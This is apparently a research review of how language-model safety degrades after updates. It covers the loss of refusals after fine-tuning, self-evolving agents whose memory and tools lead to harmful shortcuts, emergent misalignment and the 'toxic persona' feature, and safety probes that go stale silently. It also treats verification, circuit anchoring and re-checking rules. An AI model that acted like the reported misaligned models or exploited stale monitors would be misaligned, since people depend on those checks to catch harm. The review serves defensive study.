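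- They measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. In the last layer this measure rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. But it is close to zero when a refusal is almost certain and tends to grow as refusals become unlikely, so the rise could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

Copying activations from earlier layers had less effect, which is some evidence that the change happens in later layers. The study narrowed down where the change happens but did not identify a new circuit.

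The damage was easy to reverse. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten examples of refusals brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0 per cent, and after training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another. An apology tends to lead to a refusal in any model, so this last result is weak evidence about what safety behaviour survived the training. The quick recovery is consistent with the idea that refusals are a thin layer over capabilities the model already had.

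### Agents that change themselves

In these experiments, people chose the training data. Some AI agents instead improve themselves by training on tasks they have generated, keeping a memory of past work, writing new tools or reorganising how they work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested all four methods and called the harmful results "misevolution". Memories, tools and workflows are engineered components that a developer can inspect or switch off, unlike the changes that training makes to a network's weights.

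Self-training has produced results similar to those of Qi and colleagues. In a system called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. The researchers compared several models before and after this training. All became less safe, and the two they followed for 200 training steps did so gradually. The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so this appears to be another failure in combination, though the researchers observed only the models' behaviour. Later safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.8 per cent, still below its original rate.

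Memory made an agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though its weights did not change. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the summaries only as a reference raised refusals to 66.9 per cent.

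The model was the same with and without the memory, so the memory made the difference. But the researchers compared a full memory only with an empty one, so it is unclear whether the strategies caused the harm or any long text about coding would have.

A second memory experiment used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good feedback before. Several leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose harmful shortcuts like this in more than 60 per cent of cases. Without a memory, no model ever did. The researchers wrote the histories in the memory by hand to test for this problem, so the 60 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary use.

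The tool experiment separates two kinds of failure. Eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks. The first task could lead the agent to write a tool, and the second could be dangerous if the agent reused that tool carelessly. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack archives and then use it on an archive designed to overwrite system files. On average, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely. In 34.5 per cent of all second tasks, the tool was flawed, so checking it could have revealed the problem. In another 31 per cent, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, which a check of the tool alone would have missed.

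A coding agent also became less safe when an automatic method improved its workflow by having it write three answers and pick the best. Its refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. No step was harmful by itself, but the agent sometimes selected a more detailed and more dangerous answer. The researchers identified the selection step as a cause, but adding a safety instruction to it raised refusals only to 13.1 per cent.

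### Emergent misalignment

A model that loses its refusals becomes more willing to help with harmful requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can also make a model harmful when nobody asks for harm, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

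According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The second control matters because the code was insecure in both cases and only the apparent intention differed. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but 6 per cent on a broader set of 48.

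The teaching control doesn't always work. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on the two kinds of code, the model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent after training on the teaching version.

The insecure coding is a fault in the update itself, since the data taught it directly. But the data contained no praise of dictators, so the broader change needs another explanation.

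### The toxic persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect in many other ways (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

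The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Because a reward is only a number and carries very little information about how to behave in general, they suspected that the training was drawing on something the model already contained.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary described in the previous section. They trained this dictionary, which had 2.1 million entries, on text from GPT-4o's original training data, then searched it for the entries that mattered.

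1. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and found the 1,000 entries whose average activity had risen most.
2. They added each entry's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it caused misaligned answers.
3. They subtracted the most effective directions from the misaligned models' activations to see whether the behaviour stopped.

Ten entries passed both tests. The strongest, called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

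When 5 per cent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona also became substantially more active, but the model still scored 0 per cent for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples made up at least 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code data. Someone who reran only the behavioural test would have missed the earlier increase in activity.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared models trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with models trained on good advice about the same subjects. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.4 per cent for those trained on good advice. Learned features linked to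 manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safety rules became stronger, while those linked to refusals and to the model's role as an assistant became weaker.

Of the 126 learned features selected as likely causes of misalignment, 25 produced it when strengthened. Strengthening one of these made 62 per cent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, a higher share than any of the fine-tuning produced. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never caused misalignment.

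### Did the persona exist before fine-tuning?

The broad change may be a failure caused by combining the new training with an old component. The training may have strengthened that component, which then spread the bad behaviour to other subjects.

Wang and colleagues' evidence supports this. Their dictionary came from ordinary text, and the toxic persona direction worked in a GPT-4o that had not been trained on bad advice. But such a dictionary can hardly reveal anything that fine-tuning added. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same limitation and shows only which existing features became stronger or weaker. Fine-tuning may also have created components that neither study could detect.

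Nadaf tested the question more directly by looking for the persona before any training on bad advice. Nadaf ran many responses through Qwen2.5-14B twice each, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so any difference in activations came from the description. This gave a small set of directions that was similar across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then tried removing these directions from a model during training on bad advice and adding them to the original model.

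| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Trained on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Trained on bad advice, with the persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Trained on bad advice, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Original model, with the persona directions added | up to 45.4% |
| Original model, with a random direction added | 0% |

This is good evidence that the misalignment depended on a component that existed before the bad training. It doesn't show when that component first formed, because Qwen had already been trained to follow instructions.

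Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so Nadaf may have prevented the learning altogether rather than only its spread to other subjects. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by just 36 per cent. The remaining misalignment may come from other components, old or new, or the removal may work less well after training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on questions whose activations in the original model were closest to those of the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmful behaviour was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They also found no general misalignment direction that carried over from one misaligned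 model to another.

Nadaf, by contrast, found that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice had changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. But all three started from the same original model and were trained with the same method. Vetter and colleagues' results are also evidence against a single mechanism for misalignment, because the features that best caused it in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it across subjects.

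The disagreement is mostly about what the old component is. Li and colleagues also predict the change from the model's activations before the bad training, so their results don't suggest that a new component caused it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) comes closer to locating the parts involved. It ranked attention heads by their link to misalignment in several separately fine-tuned models, and three of the top five heads were the same in every model. This shows where the behaviour arises, but the heads may have been doing something else before fine-tuning.

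### Misalignment that a retest can miss

Wang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on their test. They trained a GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code for another 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent.

A good result on such a test may be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later training on harmless data eliminated misalignment on general tests but not on prompts that resembled the original bad training data. A developer who fine-tuned a misaligned model this way and reran only the general tests could wrongly conclude that the problem had gone.

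Most of this evidence comes from models trained on one kind of bad data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* warns that such models may be poor stand-ins for models trained on broad mixtures of data, so an ordinary update may not strengthen a persona in the same way.

### Probes that go out of date

An update can also make a safety monitor inaccurate even when the model's internal signals remain intact. Some developers detect things such as harmful requests with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They train the probe on one version of the model and often keep using it after the model changes.

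Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes trained on a model still work after the model is updated. The study trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four tasks: detecting harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then applied up to 12 updates to each model and tested the unchanged probes. The tests used six layers and five versions of each probe, for a total of 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and probe version.

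Duan scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how many cells lost at least 0.05 AUC, and how many ended below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable.

| Update | Cells | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the weights less precisely) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
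| LoRA adapter | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (an adapter on a quantized model) | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The frequency of large drops also depended on the task. Across all updates, they affected 57 per cent of cells for personal information, 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high stakes and 8 per cent for refusals. The refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when the adapter was meant to change refusals. A probe could also fail while the model's behaviour stayed the same, so a model that still passes its refusal test may have a monitor that no longer works.

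### Why the signal is not lost

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and harmful requests produce the activations (1, 0) while harmless ones produce (−1, 0). A probe that reads only the first number separates them. An update then rotates the activations by 90 degrees, so that harmful requests produce (0, 1) and harmless ones (0, −1). The old probe now reads 0 for both and can't separate them, but a new probe that reads the second number could. If the update had moved both kinds of request to (0, 0), no probe could separate them.

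To find out which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells. The new probes typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance, so the activations still contained the information.

Duan also repaired the old probes without any labelled examples. The method runs the same prompts through the old and new models and finds a map, A, that turns the new activations back into the old ones as closely as possible. If h is the old probe and φ′(x) is the new model's activation for prompt x, the repaired monitor computes

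h(Aφ′(x))

In the two-neuron example, A rotates every new activation back by 90 degrees. Nobody has to label the harmful prompts, because A only matches each new activation with its old counterpart.

Duan tested this method on 216 cells. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and the method repaired it in the other 111. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on pairing the old and new activations for the same prompt. The map cannot restore a distinction that the new activations no longer contain, so its success is strong evidence that the signal had moved rather than disappeared.

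A cell counted as repaired if the method recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought it above 0.70. This standard was lenient, and typical results were much better than it required. For personal information, the repaired probes scored between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, independently found the same pattern. Probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored all nine probes tested. Rotating the activations back, as in the two-neuron example, reversed only about half of the change, and reversing the rest required stretching them too.

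Both studies are therefore examples of stale evidence. The activations still contain the information that each probe was trained to detect, but the old probe no longer detects it correctly. Neither study looked for a new component. Until the probe is repaired, anyone relying on it to catch harmful requests can miss some.

A stale probe keeps producing scores, so nobody will notice the problem without retesting the probe. To help decide which probes to test first, Duan trained a program to predict the drops from information available before the update. It ranked the risks better than simple averages did, even for kinds of update it had never seen, but it had little advantage on a new model.

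## Can an earlier check be kept or renewed after a model changes?

A developer who updates a model has three main ways to avoid repeating every check from the beginning. The developer can reuse part of an earlier proof, train the model so that the parts responsible for safe behaviour barely change, or decide in advance which changes require a new check.

### What a neural-network verifier proves

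A verifier takes a network N, a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs S. It tries to prove that

for every x in X, N(x) ∉ S

For example, X could contain every image that differs slightly in brightness from one photo of a stop sign, and S could contain every answer except "stop sign". Testing could never cover all these images, because there are infinitely many. The proof covers all of them, but not any other photo.

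Most verifiers work with ranges. Take a network with one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons that receive x and −x. Each neuron passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so a verifier that adds the ranges gets an upper bound of 2 for y. It then splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. The property therefore holds. The proof took three calculations, the first of which failed to establish the property.

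This method, called branch and bound, always reaches an answer for a ReLU network if it can keep splitting, but 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Verifiers for large networks are therefore usually allowed to return "unknown" sometimes.

### Reusing the list of cases

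A verifier normally starts over after any change to the weights. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presented IVAN, a tool that reuses information from verifying the old network.

1. While verifying the old network, IVAN records the splits as a tree. The leaves are the cases that the verifier managed to prove. IVAN also records how much each split helped.
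2. It removes splits that helped little, which leaves a smaller tree.
3. It starts on the new network at the leaves of this tree and calculates the bounds for each leaf again with the new weights.
4. If the bounds for a leaf are too loose, IVAN splits that case further, giving preference to neurons that were useful to split before. If it finds an input that violates the property, it reports that input and stops.

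Suppose an update changes the small network to y = 0.9 ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). IVAN starts with the two cases, skipping the calculation that failed the first time, and finds that y is at most 0.9 in one and at most 1 in the other. If the update had instead raised the first weight to 1.2, IVAN would have found that x = 1 violates the property.

In an example with four ReLUs, Ugare and colleagues needed nine calculations to verify the updated network from scratch, five when they started from the old leaves, and three when they started from the smaller tree.

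IVAN reuses the list of cases from the old proof but none of its bounds. The cases still cover every input to the network because a neuron's input is either at least 0 or below 0, whatever the weights are. IVAN therefore produces a complete new proof, in less time than starting from scratch. However, the old and new networks must have the same architecture.

In one situation the old proof carries over without new calculations. If an update changes only the last layer, the old cases are still enough as long as

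δ ≤ m / (c × η)

Here δ is the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights), and m is the margin by which the old proof succeeded. c is the length of the vector that defines the property, and η is the maximum length of the activation vector entering the last layer. With m = 2, c = 1 and η = 10, the property still holds after any change of size 0.2 or less. An engineer can check this by measuring the change, without running the verifier again.

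Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. In the best case, the time fell from 75.54 seconds to 1.73, a 43-fold speed-up. The table shows how the speed-up for five image classifiers varied with the change to their weights. A figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

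| Change to the weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Quantization to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 |
| Quantization to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 |
| Random change of 2% to every weight | 1.29 to 1.97 |
| Random change of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 |
| Random change of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 |

With 10 per cent changes, IVAN was slower on four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2 per cent change alters a network more than quantization or fine-tuning usually does, but these tests did not include fine-tuning. They also note that an update usually changes weights in many layers, unlike a programmer's edit, which usually affects a small part of a program.

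Other information from an old proof is harder to carry over. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a tool that records which combinations of cases are impossible and reuses them for related questions about the same network. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but the tool doesn't reuse the combinations after the network changes. An update can make an impossible combination possible. In the small network, the two neurons can never both be positive, but if an update adds 0.5 to the second neuron's input, both are positive at x = 0.2. A verifier that still ruled out this combination could miss a violation.

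### The limits of sharing proofs

Sharing proofs can fail to save time even when the weights stay the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that uses templates. A template is a set of ranges for the activations at a middle layer, with a proof that any activations within those ranges lead to an allowed output. For example, a template might allow 0 to 2 for one neuron and 0 to 3 for another. If a new question produces ranges of 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 2, they fit inside the template, and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

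For a network with L layers and a template after layer k, the speed-up is roughly

1 / (1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L)

where ρ is the share of questions that fit the template, and the overhead is the cost of making and checking templates as a fraction of the normal work. With seven layers, a template after the second and 60 per cent of questions fitting, verification would be 1.75 times as fast if there were no overhead. If no questions fit and the overhead is 10 per cent, verification takes 10 per cent longer.

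Das and colleagues found that the existing method sometimes sped up verification, but slowed it by 1 to 14 per cent when few questions fitted the templates. Their tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample questions and uses templates only if they seem worthwhile. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method, and at best 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates.

They explain the failures by which neurons are stable, meaning that their input stays on one side of zero throughout the range. Suppose each of 100 questions has one unstable neuron, a different one for each question. Each question is easy to verify alone, but a template that covers all of them has 100 unstable neurons. Each unstable neuron loosens the bounds, so the verifier may be unable to prove the template.

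The study did not test updates, but its method suggests when a template could be reused after one. The proof behind a template depends only on the layers after it. If an update changes only the earlier layers, the verifier only has to check that the new activations still fit the template. A change to any later layer requires a new proof. Fine-tuning often changes layers throughout a network, so few templates could be reused afterward without being proved again.

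### Proving a range of weights safe in advance

An engineer can also do the verification work before the update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a connected region of weights in which every network meets the specification. If training produces weights outside this region, they move the weights back into it.

Suppose a network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by a single weight, and the output must never exceed 3. Any weight from 0 to 3 is safe. If fine-tuning changes the weight from 2 to 3.5, the method sets it to 3. The guarantee holds whatever data or training procedure produced the update, and nobody has to rerun the verifier. The region of safe weights has the same role as a recorded inductive invariant.

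On tests that included fine-tuning large pretrained models, the method prevented forgetting at least as well as methods that offer no guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the written specification. If the specification doesn't rule out an unwanted ability, an update could give the network that ability while keeping its weights inside the region.

### How large a network can a verifier handle?

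Each year researchers compare their verifiers in a competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the networks ranged from about 100 weights to the 138 million in VGGNet16, an image classifier. Some of the other large networks were easier to verify than their size suggests. For example, one set included networks with up to 67 million weights but only two inputs.

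Language models are transformers. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers used two networks with 68,000 to 76,000 weights, which its designers kept shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models whose refusals collapsed after fine-tuning, has about 100,000 times as many weights.

The winning verifier solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in the other 1,182. But verifiers can be wrong. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, and they eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

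Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen ran the winning verifier on 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The verifier ran out of time on 5 per cent of all the questions and on 14 per cent of those about one of the networks.

For language models, the proofs cover less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on where the 124-million-weight GPT-2 directs its attention in its first two layers, for slight variations of five samples. These bounds don't show what the model will write.

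The number of possible texts is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model might have to try every text. A verifier that can use the model's internal structure may do better, but it still needs a set of texts that it can describe compactly, such as all texts that follow a particular pattern.

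One competition benchmark limits verification to a small classifier that recognises, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier is right for every point in a box that contains the numbers for several rephrasings of a sentence. If a developer updates the language model, the same sentences may produce numbers outside the box, which the proof doesn't cover.

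### Holding a safety circuit still

When a model is too large to verify, a developer can try to protect the parts that produce safe behaviour while the rest changes. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) tried this in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* on models that train on tasks they generate themselves. Their two training methods were Absolute Zero, which Shao and colleagues had already found to make models less safe, and EVOL-RL, which improves mathematical reasoning.

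They first looked for the parts that make a model refuse harmful requests.

1. For each layer, they used a transcoder, a separate small network that describes the work of the layer's neurons as a list of learned features, few of which are active at a time.
2. They ran harmful prompts through the model and scored each learned feature. The score is the feature's activation multiplied by how much the log-probability of refusing changes per unit of that activation.
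3. They kept the features with high average scores. They did this for three collections of prompts, 1,429 in all, and took the features common to all three.

The resulting circuit contained 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of the learned features, depending on the model. To test it, the researchers changed its activations while the model answered 520 prompts from a different collection. In a small Llama model, setting the activations to zero reduced refusals from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent, while multiplying them by ten raised refusals to 99.4 per cent. Changing random sets of features, each the same size as the circuit, had no consistent effect.

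During training, the researchers compare the circuit's activations with those of the original model on 64 reference prompts and penalise any difference:

objective = reward from training − λ × difference

They define the difference as a KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. An activation is a single number, so they need a way to turn it into a distribution. One of the two ways they give leads to a simple formula for each feature:

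(new activation − old activation)² / 2σ²

where σ² is an assumed variance. If a feature's activation moves from 3 to 5 and σ is 1, the difference is 2. If it moves to 7, the difference is 8, so large changes cost far more than small ones.

The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the models refused. The first three rows are for EVOL-RL, and the results for Absolute Zero were similar.

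| Model and length of training | Before | After, no penalty | After, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 500 steps | 99.04 | 69.85 | above 95 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 500 steps | 98.65 | 75.38 | above 95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 500 steps | 96.22 | 72.13 | above 95 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | not given | 69.85 | 98.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 98.65 | 61.24 | 95.81 |

With the penalty, the models kept nearly all of what they gained from training. For example, the larger Gemma model scored 64.58 on ability tests with the penalty and 64.72 without it. Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding safe answers directly, using a separate model as the judge, but this prevented only part of the decline in refusals and reduced the gains in ability.

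The results have some weaknesses. Liu and colleagues give λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The larger value is more plausible, because the Llama model's refusals reached only about 90 per cent with λ at 0.5. The same figure, 69.85, appears for two different models, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. With λ at 0.8, the researchers say only that the model refused fewer than 18 per cent of harmless requests, which could still be one in six. Part of the high refusal rate on harmful requests may therefore come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

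### Does the guarantee cover the rest of the model?

Liu and colleagues also offer what they call a formal guarantee. If the average difference in the circuit's activations is at most ε, then the average probability of refusing a harmful prompt changes by at most

C√ε

where C is a constant. If this were true, no new component elsewhere in the model could weaken refusals as long as the circuit stayed still.

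The proof in the appendix does not establish this. Its second step assumes that the probability of refusing is approximately a function of the circuit's activations alone. The calculation therefore leaves out everything outside the circuit, including the effects a new component would have.

Suppose instead that refusing depends on the circuit's signal, s, and on a signal for compliance, r, from elsewhere in the model:

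probability of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^(r − s))

With s = 3 and r = 0, the model refuses 95 per cent of the time. Further training leaves s at 3 but raises r to 4, and refusals fall to 27 per cent. The circuit has not changed, so ε is 0 and the theorem predicts no change.

This is a realistic possibility, because Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

The experiment with the Llama model also counts against the assumption. If refusals depended only on the circuit, a model with the circuit set to zero would refuse harmless and harmful requests equally often. It still refused 48.7 per cent of harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues did not report how many harmless requests it refused in that state, but other parts of the model, which the penalty does not protect, probably produced many of the remaining refusals.

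Another theorem covers learned features that the search missed. It bounds their effect using their scores in the original model, but the proof includes the caveat that nothing constrains these features during training. A feature with a low score at the start could therefore become important later, and a circuit that forms during training has no original score.

Liu and colleagues find the circuit once and assume that it keeps its role. They cite Tigges and colleagues as evidence that circuits largely survive fine-tuning, but that study did not cover fine-tuning, and the attention heads in its circuits changed even during ordinary training.

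The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. In them, anchoring preserved refusals under two kinds of training, even over 5,000 steps. Neither kind rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, so neither put much pressure on the model to bypass the circuit. A harder test would be to fine-tune an anchored model on harmful data, or on the everyday instructions that broke refusals in Guo and colleagues' study.

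### Which changes call for a new check?

Developers and regulators mostly rely on retesting after certain changes. They revise their rules often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Rule | What calls for a new check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, October 2024 (since revised) | A fourfold increase in "effective compute" since the last full assessment, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements |
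| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A new frontier model, a change in deployment that makes the old report inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Points that the developer sets, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and any sign that the reasons for accepting a risk no longer hold |
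| US Food and Drug Administration guidance on planned changes to AI medical devices, December 2024 | Each change listed in an approved plan, using the tests in that plan |

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The EU code also expects developers to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

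Unlike the others, the American medical rules let a manufacturer make changes without applying again if its approved application described those changes and how it would make and test them. Any other change needs a new application if it could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer must also explain how the planned changes affect each other and what they do together, just as telephone engineers asked how new features would interact.

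### Do compute and time track new components?

During a model's initial training, compute is a reasonable guide to when components change. Suppose a developer had first checked Yao and colleagues' Pythia model at step 2,000. A fourfold rule would require new checks at steps 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000. At step 32,000, the developer could have caught the switch from one attention head to another, but only by examining the heads as well as the behaviour.

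The amount of compute used to update a model is a poor guide to whether it needs a new safety check. Guo and colleagues broke a Llama model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples, repeated five times. If each example had 200 tokens, the update used 100,000 tokens, while Meta's original training used about 15 trillion, or 150 million times as many. A rule that requires a new check only after a large increase in compute would miss such an update. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have a similar gap. They generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

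Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies mainly cover dangerous capabilities, so a developer may well test refusals more often than the policies require. But capabilities can also appear after little training. In Dong's experiments, whether a small Pythia model developed an induction circuit depended on the mix of data. A rule based only on compute would not account for that.

Elapsed time is even less related to new components. A model gains none if its weights stay the same for six months, while a developer can fine-tune a model in an afternoon. Regular checks are still useful because a model's surroundings change as users find new ways around its refusals and developers connect it to new tools. In Jackson's terms, elapsed time roughly tracks changes in the environment, E, rather than in the machine.

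The rules about whether an old justification still holds come closest to the right question, but they are hard to apply because a developer has to suspect a problem before testing for it. OpenAI's condition about unexpected gains in capability has the same difficulty, because someone has to measure the gain first.

The medical rules avoid this by requiring tests after every planned change, however small. This works well for a device with a narrow purpose, such as finding tumours in scans, because the manufacturer can state in advance how accurate it must remain. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all, but its developer can still run a fixed set of inexpensive tests after every change to the weights. These can include tests of any probes that monitor the model, since even a small adapter can make a probe unreliable.

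A developer could also test further when the model's internals change. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, a rule based on the activity of the toxic persona feature would have prompted more testing before the behaviour changed. But such a rule would work only for learned features that someone has already identified, so it could miss a component that formed during the update.

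## What happens when separately checked models, adapters and agents are combined?

Developers often build an AI system by connecting several models trained and checked separately. If they later improve one of the models, the whole system can get worse. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found an example in a system of three learned models that writes captions for photographs.

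1. A detector lists words for what is in the photograph, each with a confidence score.
2. A language model turns these words into 500 likely sentences, without access to the photograph.
3. A ranker compares the sentences with the photograph and picks one.

One photograph shows a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector listed all three objects but also wrongly listed "computer", and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". With "computer" removed and full confidence in the other words, the system described a person in glasses holding a teddy bear on top of a keyboard, though there was no person in the picture. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model gives a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it wrote a sentence in which a person wears them.

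A learned model can also come to depend on another component's mistakes. Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, and a heating controller trained on its readings has learned to subtract 2. If someone installs an accurate thermometer, the controller will be wrong by 2 degrees.

To measure how much corrections help, Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each model's output for 1,000 photographs. They fed the corrected output to the rest of the system and had people rate the new captions.

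| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Most corrections helped on average, so the teddy bear is an exception. Correcting activities did not help, because the language model often could not form a sensible sentence from the right verb, as in "A woman holding an office". The fall of 0.7 percentage points amounts to seven photographs and could be chance. Improving the ranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most.

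### Models without specifications

Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that these failures resemble feature interactions and that their root cause is a lack of specifications. They compare the captioning system with a program that calculates a person's income, then deductions, then tax return. If the return is wrong, an engineer can check each step against the tax rules and find the faulty one.

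An image-captioning system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The detector had listed a blender, but with a confidence of only 0.57. The language model had generated the sentence but ranked it 108th out of 500, and the ranker selected it anyway. Each model contributed to the mistake, and no specification defines which of them should have prevented it.

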